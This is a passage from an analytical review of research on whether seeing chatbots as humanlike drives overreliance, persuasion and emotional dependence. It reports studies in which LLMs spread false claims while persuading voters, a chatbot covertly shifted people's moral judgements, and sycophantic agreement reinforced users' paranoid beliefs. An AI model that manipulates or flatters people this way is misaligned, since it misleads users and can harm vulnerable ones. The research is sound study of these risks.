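The machine video did seem to make people more careful. Participants in all groups agreed with Theta less often when it contradicted itself (62%) than when its answers were consistent (85%). In the machine group, agreement with contradictory answers was lower still, at 57%. Yet the video had not reduced the mental capacities that people attributed to LLMs. Perhaps learning that LLMs predict words leads people to expect nonsense, whatever they think about LLMs' minds.

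The experiment doesn't rule out an effect of anthropomorphism on reliance. The companion video raised ratings by only about half a point, and each agreement rate was uncertain by roughly five percentage points in either direction. Working through the questions also seems to have weakened the video's effect, since people in the companion group who rated LLMs after using Theta attributed less thinking to them than those who rated them before. Participants had nothing to gain or lose from their answers, and viewers who had just accepted that LLMs can be like close friends had not formed a friendship with Theta.

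## Does seeing a chatbot as humanlike make people follow its advice or change their views?

Many researchers think it does. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), a review, lists several properties of LLMs that can contribute to overreliance and calls humanlike language the most fundamental. On this view, a chatbot's follow-up questions and expressions of empathy lead people to think it is more competent and trustworthy than it really is.

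If so, people who see more of a mind in a chatbot should follow its advice more often, including its bad advice, and should be easier to persuade. Researchers have tested the prediction about advice fairly directly but have hardly tested the one about persuasion.

### Advice about country populations

*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) compared what 410 American adults believed about ChatGPT with how often they took advice labelled as ChatGPT's. Each person answered 40 questions about which of two countries, such as Colombia and Germany, had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw "ChatGPT's choice" and could keep or change their own. The advice really came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, which let the researchers control its accuracy and format.

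The researchers measured how often people switched answers when the advice disagreed with them. The advice disagreed on about 15 of the 40 questions, and people switched on about nine of those. Each question had only two possible answers, so every switch either corrected a mistake or introduced one. Participants' accuracy was 62.7% before the advice and 63.1% after it, so about half of the switches must have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

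In a separate task, the same people rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on consciousness and on 20 mental capacities. Ratings averaged 59 for the ten capacities related to intelligence, such as planning, reasoning and memory, and 12 for the ten related to experience, such as happiness, fear and guilt. Forty-three percent of people gave ChatGPT the lowest possible rating for consciousness.

People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT took more of its advice, switching roughly three or four percentage points more often for every ten extra points of attributed intelligence. People who attributed more experience to it took less of its advice. The usual test gave only weak evidence for this link (p = 0.042), though a Bayesian analysis supported it more strongly.

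Consciousness ratings correlated at −0.10 with advice-taking, accounting for about 1% of the variation in it. The researchers had planned to recruit 200 people but added more when the results were inconclusive, which makes ordinary p-values hard to interpret. They therefore also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how likely the results are under two hypotheses. The results were about 50 times as likely if consciousness ratings and advice-taking were unrelated as if they were positively related.

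These results are a problem for any single scale of anthropomorphism. Suppose Priya gives ChatGPT 80 for intelligence and 1 for experience, while Tom gives it 41 and 40. Their totals are the same, but the study suggests that Priya is more likely to take its advice. A questionnaire that adds up both kinds of item could show no link with advice-taking because the two opposite links cancel out. This may have happened with ratings of consciousness, which were higher when people attributed more of either quality to ChatGPT.

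The trust game results also fit this distinction. Humanlike design did not increase the amounts people sent, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that it did not increase their ratings of the chatbot's intelligence either.

### What people say about trust

People who thought ChatGPT was more conscious did say they trusted its advice more in general, with a correlation of 0.25. A study that measured only stated trust would therefore have seemed to confirm the critics' fear. Colombatto and colleagues cite earlier research in which making an agent more humanlike also affected people's stated trust more than their behavior.

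The study also asked participants how often they used companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI. Those who used them more often attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT but took less of its advice. Critics worry most about these users, but the advice here was a general-purpose chatbot's estimate of Colombia's population, and they might treat advice from their own companion differently.

These results are all correlations, and the quiz covered facts in which nobody had a personal stake. Someone deciding whether to leave her husband might care more about whether an adviser seems to understand feelings, and Colombatto and colleagues acknowledge that experience could matter more for such advice. On questions of fact, though, Daniel's belief that his chatbot suffers gives little reason to expect him to follow its advice. Maria seems more likely than Daniel to follow a chatbot's advice if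 she thinks it reasons well but feels nothing.

### When the advice is wrong

The population quiz included a good deal of wrong advice, but the main analysis did not separate good switches from bad ones. Chen and colleagues' experiment with Theta, a fictional LLM, is a clearer test of overreliance because half of Theta's answers were wrong by design. Participants answered about 67% of the questions correctly when Theta was right and 25% when it was wrong.

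Participants agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong (80%) than when it was right (71%). The researchers suggest that participants may have started with mistaken beliefs. Some of the true answers do sound unlikely. For example, according to the answer key, human eyes have more than a million moving parts.

An exploratory analysis tested whether people's agreement with Theta was related to the mental capacities they attributed to LLMs. Each extra point for thinking, on a seven-point scale, was associated with about 18% higher odds of agreeing (for example, a chance of about 78% instead of 75%). Attributed emotion had no detectable link with agreement. The positive link with intelligence has therefore appeared in two separate samples, but the negative link with experience has appeared in only one. The analysis pooled right and wrong answers, so it doesn't show that people who attribute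 more thinking are especially likely to accept mistakes.

This correlation also helps explain why the companion video barely changed reliance. The video raised ratings of how much chatbots think by half a point. Even if the correlation were entirely causal, with higher ratings making people agree more, a rise of that size would increase agreement by only about 1.5 percentage points, far too little for the experiment to detect.

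The content of an answer has a clearer effect on whether people rely on it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 308 participants, which Chen and colleagues used as the basis for theirs. When the LLM explained its answers, people relied on them more, whether they were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers that came with sources or contained inconsistencies. An answer can have these features without seeming humanlike, just as a good reference book gives explanations and sources.

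Anthropomorphism could still matter once people discover a mistake. Colombatto and colleagues cite an older study in which people who saw an automated agent make errors lost less trust in it if it was more humanlike. Their own quiz couldn't test this because they never told participants which advice was wrong. A user who catches a chatbot inventing a court case might forgive it if they see it as a colleague, but stop using it if they see it as a search tool. To find out, researchers studying overreliance would need to follow people after they discover a mistake.

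### Facts and political persuasion

The largest experiments on persuasion have been political. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which 19 LLMs argued for set positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with each position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the ratings of people who had a persuasive conversation with those of people who didn't.

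Most versions shifted opinions by about 7 to 12 points. The researchers also varied how they built and instructed the chatbots, and the table gives the extra shift from several of these changes.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| A later version of GPT-4o, of about the same size but with different final training | 3.50 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.94 |
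| Sending whichever candidate reply another model predicts will persuade most (open models) | 2.32 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.59 |
| Tailoring arguments to the person | 0.43 |

The researchers randomly assigned one of eight instructions to each conversation, and the instruction to use facts and evidence worked best. The alternatives included storytelling and deep canvassing, a technique in which a campaigner listens without judging and draws out a person's own experiences. If people mainly changed their minds because a chatbot seemed to understand them, we might expect these more personal approaches to work better than facts and evidence.

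The chatbots' claims were not always true, and the methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that a version designed to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by an estimated 16 points on average, and by 26 among people who initially disagreed. False claims can lead people to change their minds more than the evidence justifies, even if they see the chatbot as just a machine.

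Vargiu and Nai also describe a 2025 study in *Nature* by Lin and colleagues, in which more than 2,300 Americans discussed the 2024 presidential election with a chatbot that favored Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. A three-round conversation moved support toward the chatbot's candidate by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, more than the average political advertisement does. About a third of the effect remained a month later. Conversations about policy were more persuasive than those about personality. A similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs produced shifts of at least 10 points.

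Lin and colleagues looked for 27 rhetorical strategies in the conversations, and giving factual information was one of the strongest predictors of persuasion. The chatbots used emotional appeals less often, and these were less persuasive. This is weaker evidence than the randomized comparison, because a chatbot may give more facts when the conversation is already going well. As in the British experiments, some of the factual claims were wrong, especially in arguments for right-leaning candidates.

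*Just the Facts* (2026) gives more direct evidence. It tested several variations of a dialogue in which an AI argues against a conspiracy theory that the participant believes. Only removing the facts made the dialogue clearly less persuasive. Cutting the AI's replies to about half their length made no clear difference.

### Conversation and tailoring

If a sense of dealing with someone makes people easier to persuade, a conversation should work better than a text. Evidence on this is mixed. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two experiments with GPT-4, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819. They randomly assigned people to a control group or to one of four kinds of persuasion:

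- one generic message
- one message tailored to the reader's traits and beliefs
- a six-turn conversation in which the chatbot argued its case
- a six-turn "motivational interview", a method from counseling that draws out a person's own reasons for change

The researchers predicted that persuasion would increase in that order, but all four approaches moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points, and neither tailoring nor conversation clearly improved on the generic message. The interview did not stand out, even though it was the approach most like talking to a sympathetic person.

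The experiments could detect a 2-point difference, so they should have detected an advantage for conversation as large as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found. The results may conflict because the topics differed. Many people already have firm opinions about immigration, but few have thought much about all 707 British issues. A conversation can also include more facts than a 200-word message, so its advantage in the British experiments may have little to do with feeling that someone is there.

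Studies more consistently find that tailoring has a small effect. Hackenburg and colleagues tried several methods, and none added more than 1 point. Lin and colleagues at first identified tailoring as the most effective strategy, but found no significant difference when they added a comparison group whose chatbot did not tailor its arguments.

### The same arguments in a different manner

None of these political experiments isolates humanlike design, because changing a chatbot's strategy also changes its arguments. A small early experiment by Novozhilova, Huang and colleagues (2024), *Will you donate money to a chatbot?*, came closer. It analyzed data from 76 students who chatted on a mock website for an animal charity. Half chatted with "Benji", which had a picture of a robot and said it loved animals and had worked at the charity for two years. The others chatted with a chatbot that had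 no name or story. A researcher in another room typed every reply from a script.

The chatbot then asked how much of a possible $10 raffle prize the student would donate. Benji raised no more than the nameless version, and students who saw the chatbot as more humanlike did not give more as a result. But 82% offered the full $10, so there was almost no room for Benji to raise more. It is also easy to give away money one hasn't won.

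Another problem is that one of the study's two scales for anthropomorphism measured how likable, pleasant and friendly the chatbot seemed, and people could describe a machine that way without seeing it as humanlike. The study is therefore weak evidence that humanlike design doesn't help. Novozhilova and colleagues cite one earlier experiment in which a human name made donations more likely and another in which humanlike language made people less willing to give.

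Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, ran a much larger test using GPT-5.4. They asked 407 British adults to imagine a city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting aside money for risks, and participants decided whether to approve it. An AI assistant then argued against the experts, using the same prewritten points with everyone. The city and experts were fictional, so nobody had prior opinions about them.

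The researchers varied whether the assistant was warm and whether it was "contextualized". A warm assistant greeted participants, praised their questions and used emojis. A contextualized one explained its points through the person's job, studies or hobbies. For example, it might compare a risk budget to spare beds on a ward when talking to a nurse.

The assistant with neither feature was the most persuasive. Adding only warmth or only personal context reduced the shift away from the experts by about 7 points out of 100, while the assistant with both features was about as persuasive as the plain one. The evidence for each effect is modest (p between 0.017 and 0.033), and the separate effects were no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for the length and readability of the answers. But there is no sign in the data that a warmer manner made identical arguments more convincing.

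Many participants changed their decisions regardless of the chatbot's manner. In each of the four groups, between 54% and 60% of those who had approved the budget rejected it after the chat. Only 9.5% of those who had rejected it switched to approving it. This shows that a plain assistant can lead many people to set aside expert advice, but it doesn't show overreliance, because the decision had no correct answer.

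Yazan and colleagues also asked about two kinds of trust. People who trusted the assistant's competence more moved further from the experts, while those with more emotional trust, roughly a feeling of comfort in relying on it, moved less. This resembles the pattern for intelligence and experience in the population quiz. But the two kinds of trust were strongly correlated, so their separate effects are hard to estimate, and participants rated them only after making their decisions.

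The warmth in this experiment was also shallow, and an emoji and a "Great question" may come across as salesmanship. Good listening is harder to fake, and Hruschka and Appel tested something closer to it in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, with 1,035 American adults who knew they were talking to an AI. The AI argued against one of each participant's most extreme political views, on subjects such as gun regulation or aid to Ukraine. One version was firm and direct, while another acknowledged the participant's view, hedged its own claims and asked questions. A control group chatted about a nonpolitical topic.

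Participants' views became less extreme after they talked to a chatbot that argued with them, whether its manner was blunt or receptive. The receptive chatbot also left people feeling warmer toward humans who disagreed with them, more aware of the limits of their own knowledge, and more willing to talk again with human or AI opponents.

Manner mattered here, mostly for how people felt about their opponents and about further discussion. That could also affect persuasion over time, because a chatbot whose manner brings someone back every evening has many more chances to present arguments than one the person uses only once. Experiments that end after one conversation can't measure this effect.

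### Moral judgements

People can also change their views without finding a chatbot especially appealing. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Each participant then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their ratings, and had neutral conversations with another chatbot for four others.

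The persuading chatbot tried to lower ratings above the midpoint by arguing for leniency, and to raise ratings below it by arguing for strictness. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and were 6.8 at the follow-up. Among the 26 people with low ratings, those ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Average ratings in the control condition hardly changed.

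Participants found the two chatbots about equally likable and convincing. Nobody asked them whether the chatbot had tried to change their minds, so the study doesn't establish Teng and colleagues' conclusion that people were unaware of the influence. With 53 participants, it could also have missed a modest difference in liking. Still, the result suggests that a chatbot can shift someone's judgement without being liked more than an ordinary one.

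The shifts may also be smaller than they appear, because the chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people repeat them. For example, a student who chose 8 on a bad morning might choose 7 in the afternoon without talking to anyone. The average control rating would not show this drift because it started near the midpoint, but the researchers report that further analyses ruled the drift out. They also describe the effects as growing stronger over the two weeks, but the change after the first session was not statistically significant.

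### Do people who anthropomorphize more change their views more?

No study appears to have shown that people who see a chatbot as more humanlike are more easily persuaded by it. The experiments on politics and morality show that chatbots can change views, and some show which methods work. To test the role of anthropomorphism, researchers would also need to measure, before the conversation, how much intelligence and experience each person attributed to the chatbot, then check whether either predicted the change in views. The donation study tried something similar and found no link, but it had only 76 participants and almost no variation in donations, so it was very unlikely to detect one.

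Three kinds of indirect evidence suggest that any link between seeing a chatbot as humanlike and being influenced by it is weak, at least in short conversations. Facts persuade people more than a personal approach does, warmth did not make the same arguments more persuasive, and people who attributed more capacity for experience to an LLM did not take more of its advice. Seeing a chatbot as intelligent might well predict being persuaded by it, since people have reason to listen to someone who seems to know a lot. But critics of chatbots that seem to have feelings worry about a different danger.

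### Long relationships and delusions

Confiding in a chatbot for a year is different from being paid by researchers to discuss rent control with one for nine minutes. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Technological folie à deux* that the greatest danger comes from long emotional relationships with chatbots. The title refers to a psychiatric condition in which two people share and reinforce the same delusion. Two members of the team work in British mental health clinics and report seeing patients with emerging psychosis or mania whose thinking seemed to have developed in this way.

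They describe a feedback loop. Suppose a man suspects that his coworkers are plotting against him and tells a chatbot. Because chatbots tend to agree with their users, it replies that his suspicion makes sense. He writes back with more certainty, and the chatbot agrees more strongly because it bases its reply on everything he has written so far. The same loop can strengthen his belief that the chatbot is a friend who understands him. As he withdraws from other people, he loses those who might have told him that he was wrong.

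This process differs from political persuasion, in which a chatbot argues for a view that the person doesn't yet hold. Here the chatbot agrees with what the man already believes and may not need good arguments, so anthropomorphism could play a larger role. If he sees the chatbot as a separate mind that has weighed the matter, he may count its agreement as independent evidence, which he would have little reason to do if he saw it as a program that builds on his own words. Even believing that the chatbot has feelings could matter, by making him more willing to confide in it and less willing to doubt it.

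The evidence for the loop itself is preliminary. Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 ten-turn conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with varying levels of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This shows that the model's replies can become more paranoid, but an LLM playing a paranoid user may not react as a real person would.

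Cases from clinics and news reports can't show what anthropomorphism contributed. Someone who is becoming psychotic may start to see hidden intentions everywhere, including in a chatbot, so believing that it has a mind could be a symptom of psychosis rather than a cause. They may also talk to it more because they are frightened and sleeping badly. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that there is little direct evidence that anthropomorphism makes people more likely to change their beliefs, and they cite the population quiz as evidence that perceived intelligence matters more than perceived consciousness.

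That quiz is weak evidence about their hypothesis, though, because it measured whether people accepted a stranger's correction about a fact, not whether they trust a familiar voice that agrees with them. Researchers could test the hypothesis better by following regular users for several months, measuring early on how much of a mind they attribute to their chatbot and later how certain they have become of the beliefs they discuss with it. They could not ethically encourage delusions, but they could study ordinary grievances, such as a user's conviction that her sister has always resented her.

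## Does seeing a chatbot as humanlike predict emotional dependence?

In several surveys of companion chatbot users, people who saw their chatbot as more humanlike tended to report more emotional dependence on it, and the link was fairly strong. It is much less clear whether anthropomorphism causes the dependence, or whether what the questionnaires measure is harmful. When researchers had people talk to Replika every day for three weeks, those who saw it as more humanlike mostly said it had helped their relationships.

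### Surveys of chatbot users

*When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* reports a survey of 666 adults in China, recruited between February and April 2026 from online communities for users of companion chatbots. About a third used a chatbot mainly for role play or virtual romance, and another third mainly to get psychological support or confide in it.

Participants rated how humanlike their chatbot seemed, how dependent they were on it and how lonely they were. They also answered questions about "need satisfaction", a concept from self-determination theory, which holds that people need to act freely, feel connected to others and feel capable. Users scored high if they felt free to be themselves with the chatbot, felt accepted by it and could express themselves well to it.

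| | Correlation with dependence | Link with dependence after adjusting for the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Need satisfaction | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Loneliness | 0.19 | 0.02 (not significant) |

So anthropomorphism was the best predictor of the three. The adjusted figure means that if two users are equally lonely and satisfied, but one scores a standard deviation higher on anthropomorphism, we would expect that user to score 0.39 standard deviations higher on dependence. Loneliness barely predicted dependence once the researchers adjusted for the other two.

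The researchers theorize that people come to depend on a humanlike chatbot because it satisfies their needs. The link from anthropomorphism to need satisfaction was 0.57, and the link from need satisfaction to dependence was 0.32. Their product, 0.18, is about a third of the total association between anthropomorphism and dependence.

As the title suggests, the researchers also expected loneliness to strengthen the link between need satisfaction and dependence. It did in the full sample, where the link was about 0.23 among less lonely people and 0.41 among lonelier ones. But the effect of loneliness was smaller and no longer statistically significant among the 583 people who mainly used one of the five companion platforms named in the survey, and much stronger among the 83 who chose "other". The claim in the title therefore depends heavily on a small group using a mixture of products.

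An earlier model, tested on 516 Chinese users in *How social anxiety leads to problematic use of conversational AI* (Hu, Mao and Kim, 2023), starts with social anxiety. *People with social anxiety more likely to become overdependent* (Hedrih, 2023) describes the proposed sequence, in which socially anxious people become lonely, loneliness leads them to brood, and brooding leads them to use conversational AI problematically. Anthropomorphism had a different role in this model, where social anxiety predicted problematic use more strongly among people who attributed a mind to the AI, for example by agreeing that it "is able to think by itself".

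The two models differ on how much risk a relaxed, sociable man faces if he is convinced that his chatbot has a mind. The 2026 model predicts that this belief raises his risk of dependence. In the 2023 model, the belief matters mainly by making social anxiety riskier, and he has little social anxiety. Petrova (2025), in *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use*, describes a study with a result closer to the 2023 model. People who feared rejection were more prone to problematic use, especially if they had bonded with the AI and tended to see it as humanlike.

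The 2023 paper appeared online only months after ChatGPT's release, so many participants were probably describing voice assistants and other older programs. The later results suggest that the link between seeing a mind in a machine and depending on it extends beyond those programs.

### Running the model backwards

These surveys can't show whether anthropomorphism leads to dependence or the reverse. Adding an intermediate step, such as need satisfaction, doesn't solve this if researchers measure everything at the same time, even though the results then resemble a mechanism.

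The correlations in the 2026 Chinese survey could also fit a theory in which dependence comes first. People who have come to need a chatbot would feel more accepted by it, which would make it seem more humanlike to them. The correlation between dependence and need satisfaction is 0.53, and the published correlations imply a link of 0.38 between need satisfaction and anthropomorphism among equally dependent people. The indirect path is then 0.53 × 0.38 = 0.20, slightly larger than the 0.18 for the researchers' own order. This difference doesn't favor the reversed theory, because both orders reproduce the correlations equally well.

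A common cause, such as depression, is also possible. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found that problematic use is associated with mental health symptoms.

Recruiting participants from online communities for companion chatbot users is a further problem, because it probably misses people who quit. Some may have found the chatbot eerily humanlike and deleted it, while others may have seen it as a clever toy and lost interest after a week. Leaving them out can make the link between anthropomorphism and dependence look stronger or weaker than it is among everyone who tries such a chatbot.

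### Seven kinds of user

People who score high on a dependence scale can also lead quite different lives. *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) surveyed 404 people, nearly all American, who had used a companion chatbot at least weekly for a month or more. Most used Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI or Replika. Curiosity about the technology made up 31% of the reasons participants gave for starting, and companionship only about 12%.

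People who had longer sessions were slightly lonelier (a correlation of 0.10), but frequency of use was not significantly linked to loneliness. Problematic use predicted loneliness better, and was still linked to it after the researchers adjusted for neuroticism, agreeableness, social network size and other factors. Neuroticism and having few social contacts were both about twice as strongly linked to loneliness as problematic use was.

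The researchers then used a computer program to sort participants into groups with similar answers. The table shows each group's share of the sample and its average scores, in standard deviations above or below the overall average.

| Group | Share | Loneliness | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled dependent users | 18% | −0.24 | +0.75 |
| Lonely moderate users | 14% | +0.68 | +0.59 |
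| Socially challenged frequent users | 11% | +0.70 | +0.14 |
| Lonely light users | 15% | +0.60 | 0.00 |
| Well-adjusted moderate users | 23% | −0.63 | −0.28 |
| Disengaged light users | 8% | −0.01 | −0.56 |
| AI-wary light users | 12% | −0.54 | −1.00 |

The first two groups had the highest scores for problematic use, with no significant difference between them. The "fulfilled dependent" users were less lonely than average and reported that their chatbots had improved their dealings with people. The "lonely moderate" users, however, were lonely, had few social contacts and preferred chatbots to humans. Liu and colleagues compare the fulfilled dependent users to enthusiastic gamers, who can spend long hours on a hobby and benefit from it.

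The seven groups probably aren't distinct types of user. The silhouette score, which measures how much closer people are to their own group than to the next nearest one, runs from −1 to 1. Here it was −0.04, so the groups overlap heavily, and a different method could easily have produced five groups or nine. The first two groups still show that some people with high problematic-use scores are lonely and some aren't, because that finding doesn't require sharp boundaries.

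The survey had no standard measure of anthropomorphism, so it can't show whether the fulfilled users saw their chatbots as more or less humanlike than the lonely users did. Its results are still a reason to look closely at what "problematic use" means.

### What dependence scales count as harm

Researchers adapted many of these scales from older questionnaires about other technologies. Hu and colleagues replaced social media with conversational AI in the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, and Liu and colleagues adapted a scale for problematic internet use. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, a 2026 review, counts at least seven instruments for chatbots, each supported by only a few studies. According to *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, at least four scales measure "ChatGPT addiction", all based on the criteria for substance use disorders.

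Borrowed items can count heavy use as harm. One item in the 2023 survey was "I spend a lot of time thinking about conversational AI". Many people now work with chatbots, so a programmer or a teacher could agree with this for ordinary reasons, whereas a gambler who agrees with the equivalent statement about betting may well be in trouble. *People are not becoming “AIholic”* argues that calling a behavior addictive requires convincing evidence of impaired control and negative consequences.

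Scales can also count affection as harm. Three of the six dependence items in the 2026 Chinese survey concern control: failing to cut down, feeling irritable or anxious without access, and continuing use despite knowing it is harmful. The other three concern the relationship, including "I feel that my AI companion really understands me as a person". Happily married people would say the same of their spouses, so agreeing with this item is not in itself a sign of harm.

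That item also inflates the correlation with anthropomorphism, because the same survey measures anthropomorphism by asking whether the chatbot understands subtle meanings and the user's emotions, and whether it seems to truly care. People who feel understood will therefore score higher on both scales, whether or not they have trouble controlling their use.

Overlapping wording is unlikely to explain the whole correlation. If it did, the researchers' model should have predicted the item about feeling understood much better than the one about failing to cut down. Instead, it reduced the squared error of a simple guess by 28% for the first and 30% for the second. But after allowing for measurement error, the researchers estimated the correlation between the control items and the relationship items at 0.9998, and it is hard to believe that losing control and feeling understood are that closely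 related. Some participants may have formed a general opinion of their relationship with the chatbot and repeated it for every item.

The wider literature has similar problems. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use. Most were surveys taken at one point in time, and 20 used students. Researchers often used "dependence", "addiction" and "overreliance" interchangeably. One study of "reliance" was about emotional bonds, and one study of "problematic use" was about plagiarism and cheating. The review therefore regrouped the studies by what they had measured. Those on emotional dependence linked it to anthropomorphism, loneliness, anxious attachment and seeing the AI as warm, so the Chinese survey is not alone in its main result.

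*A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026) suggests separating what people use a chatbot for from how well they control their use. Someone can confide in a chatbot every night and stop easily when a friend comes to stay, while someone who uses one only for work can be unable to write an email without it. Yan reserves the word "dependent" for cases with impaired control or harm to a person's life, so frequent use or affection alone isn't enough. Yan judged that none of the review's 22 studies with direct evidence about users could firmly establish cause. One person chose and graded all the studies without keeping complete search records, so the exact counts matter less than the distinction between purpose and control.

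These scales can also miss people who consider themselves dependent. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) questioned 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly, and 74 agreed that they were dependent on them. But on average, these 74 disagreed with the statements in existing dependence scales, including "I rely too much on AI chatbots". They mostly described handing over schoolwork, decisions and searches for information, and only five used chatbots for companionship. Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales don't match young people's experience. However, low scores on scales of emotional dependence may be correct, since a student who can't start an essay without ChatGPT may have no emotional tie to it.

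A better measure would score affection, time spent, failed attempts to stop, distress without access and neglect of other people separately. Researchers could then test whether anthropomorphism predicts each one. If it predicted only affection, there would be much less reason to worry.

### Loneliness and chatbot use over a year

Surveying the same people repeatedly gives better evidence about what comes first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia over 12 months. In each of the four surveys, held four months apart, between 26% and 30% of participants reported using chatbots socially, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026). Social use included regular conversation,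 companionship and advice on life decisions.

Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt in the past four months and with a broader measure of how socially connected they were.

| | Does loneliness predict more social chatbot use later? | Does more social chatbot use predict loneliness later? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation (one question) | Yes | Yes |
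| Social connection (broader measure) | Yes | Not significantly |

Both measures suggest that lonely people turn to chatbots, but only the single question suggests that chatbots then make them lonelier. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Elizabeth Dunn explains that social connection is more stable and closer to a person's self-image, so she expects chatbot use to change it less. For example, a man who gradually replaces his Friday calls to his brother with a chatbot may feel more isolated but still accurately describe himself as someone with a close family.

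That explanation is plausible, but the difference between the two measures could also be due to chance. A significant result on one measure but not the other doesn't show that the two effects differ. Folk and Dunn also urge caution. The analyses were exploratory, and answers to a single question can shift with passing moods.

Repeated surveys can't rule out every other cause either. A woman whose marriage is slowly failing may ask a chatbot for advice in March and feel more isolated in July because of the marriage. Folk and Dunn tracked events such as breakups and moves, which did not predict more chatbot use, but a marriage can go wrong for a long time before it produces an event that a survey would record. Only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys.

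*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, a smaller study, surveyed students three times and found a more favorable pattern. Students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported also predicted more social anxiety later, and social anxiety predicted more loneliness. The researchers tried to separate changes within each student from lasting differences between students, but their statistical model failed to produce a solution. The results may therefore partly reflect lasting differences between students who find chatbots supportive and those who don't.

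Experiments avoid this problem, though so far they have been short. In one, described in UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 296 first-semester students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot was no better than the journal.

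All of this is about whether loneliness and chatbot use affect each other, not whether anthropomorphism plays a part. If a chatbot does make some people lonelier, that may be because they find it so humanlike that they stop calling their friends, or just because using it takes up their evenings, as watching television would.

### Three weeks with Replika

Guingrich and Graziano ran one of the few long experiments that measured both anthropomorphism and effects on people's social lives. They randomly assigned 183 people aged 18 to 72 to chat with Replika or play the New York Times word games Wordle, Connections and the Mini Crossword. Both groups had to do their task for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days and submit screenshots as proof. Participants completed surveys on days 1, 7, 14 and 21. The 155 people who finished, 78 with Replika and 77 with word games, did their task on an average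 of 6.6 days a week. The researchers paid bonuses for frequent use, so this frequency doesn't show that people enjoyed the task.

Overall, after three weeks, the people who used a companion chatbot did not differ significantly from the other group in loneliness, social health or how much they thought their task had affected their relationships. Social health here means satisfaction with friendships, family, community and daily life.

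The groups did differ in how much they wanted company, support or someone to talk to. After a week, the Replika group averaged 1.95 on a five-point scale and the word-game group 1.46, both between "very slightly or not at all" and "a little". The gap was similar after two weeks but no longer significant on day 21. Guingrich and Graziano interpret the difference as a greater desire to connect with other people, but the questions don't mention people, and some participants may have wanted to talk to Replika.

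In the Replika group, wanting company at the start predicted anthropomorphism, but loneliness did not. Neither predicted it among people who played word games, so wanting company doesn't seem to make people attribute minds to whatever they interact with.

The trial is less informative about which other traits matter, because the researchers tried 29 predictors on only 78 people. With that few people, 29 random variables would be expected to "explain" about 38% of the variation (29 divided by 77), and choosing the best-fitting combination makes the result look even better.

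The model the researchers chose this way has some odd features that suggest it fits quirks of the sample. In it, people who believed more strongly that AI can have experiences anthropomorphized Replika less, even though the anthropomorphism score includes questions about whether Replika can feel pain, fear and love. The largest coefficient, −2.27 on a scale of about seven points, was for people who preferred to describe their sexual orientation in their own words, and there can only have been a few of them. The more conservative LASSO model dropped both predictors.

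### Did seeing Replika as humanlike matter?

Participants rated how harmful or helpful their task had been for their social interactions and for their relationships with family and friends. A rating of 4 meant neither. To measure the size of the impact, Guingrich and Graziano counted how far each rating was from 4, so ratings of 2 and 6 both counted as an impact of 2.

In the Replika group, anthropomorphism correlated at 0.52 with the size of this perceived impact, most of which was positive. People who saw Replika as more like a person tended to rate its effect on their relationships as more helpful. On the original scale, from harmful to helpful, the correlation was 0.61 on day 7 and 0.71 on day 21.

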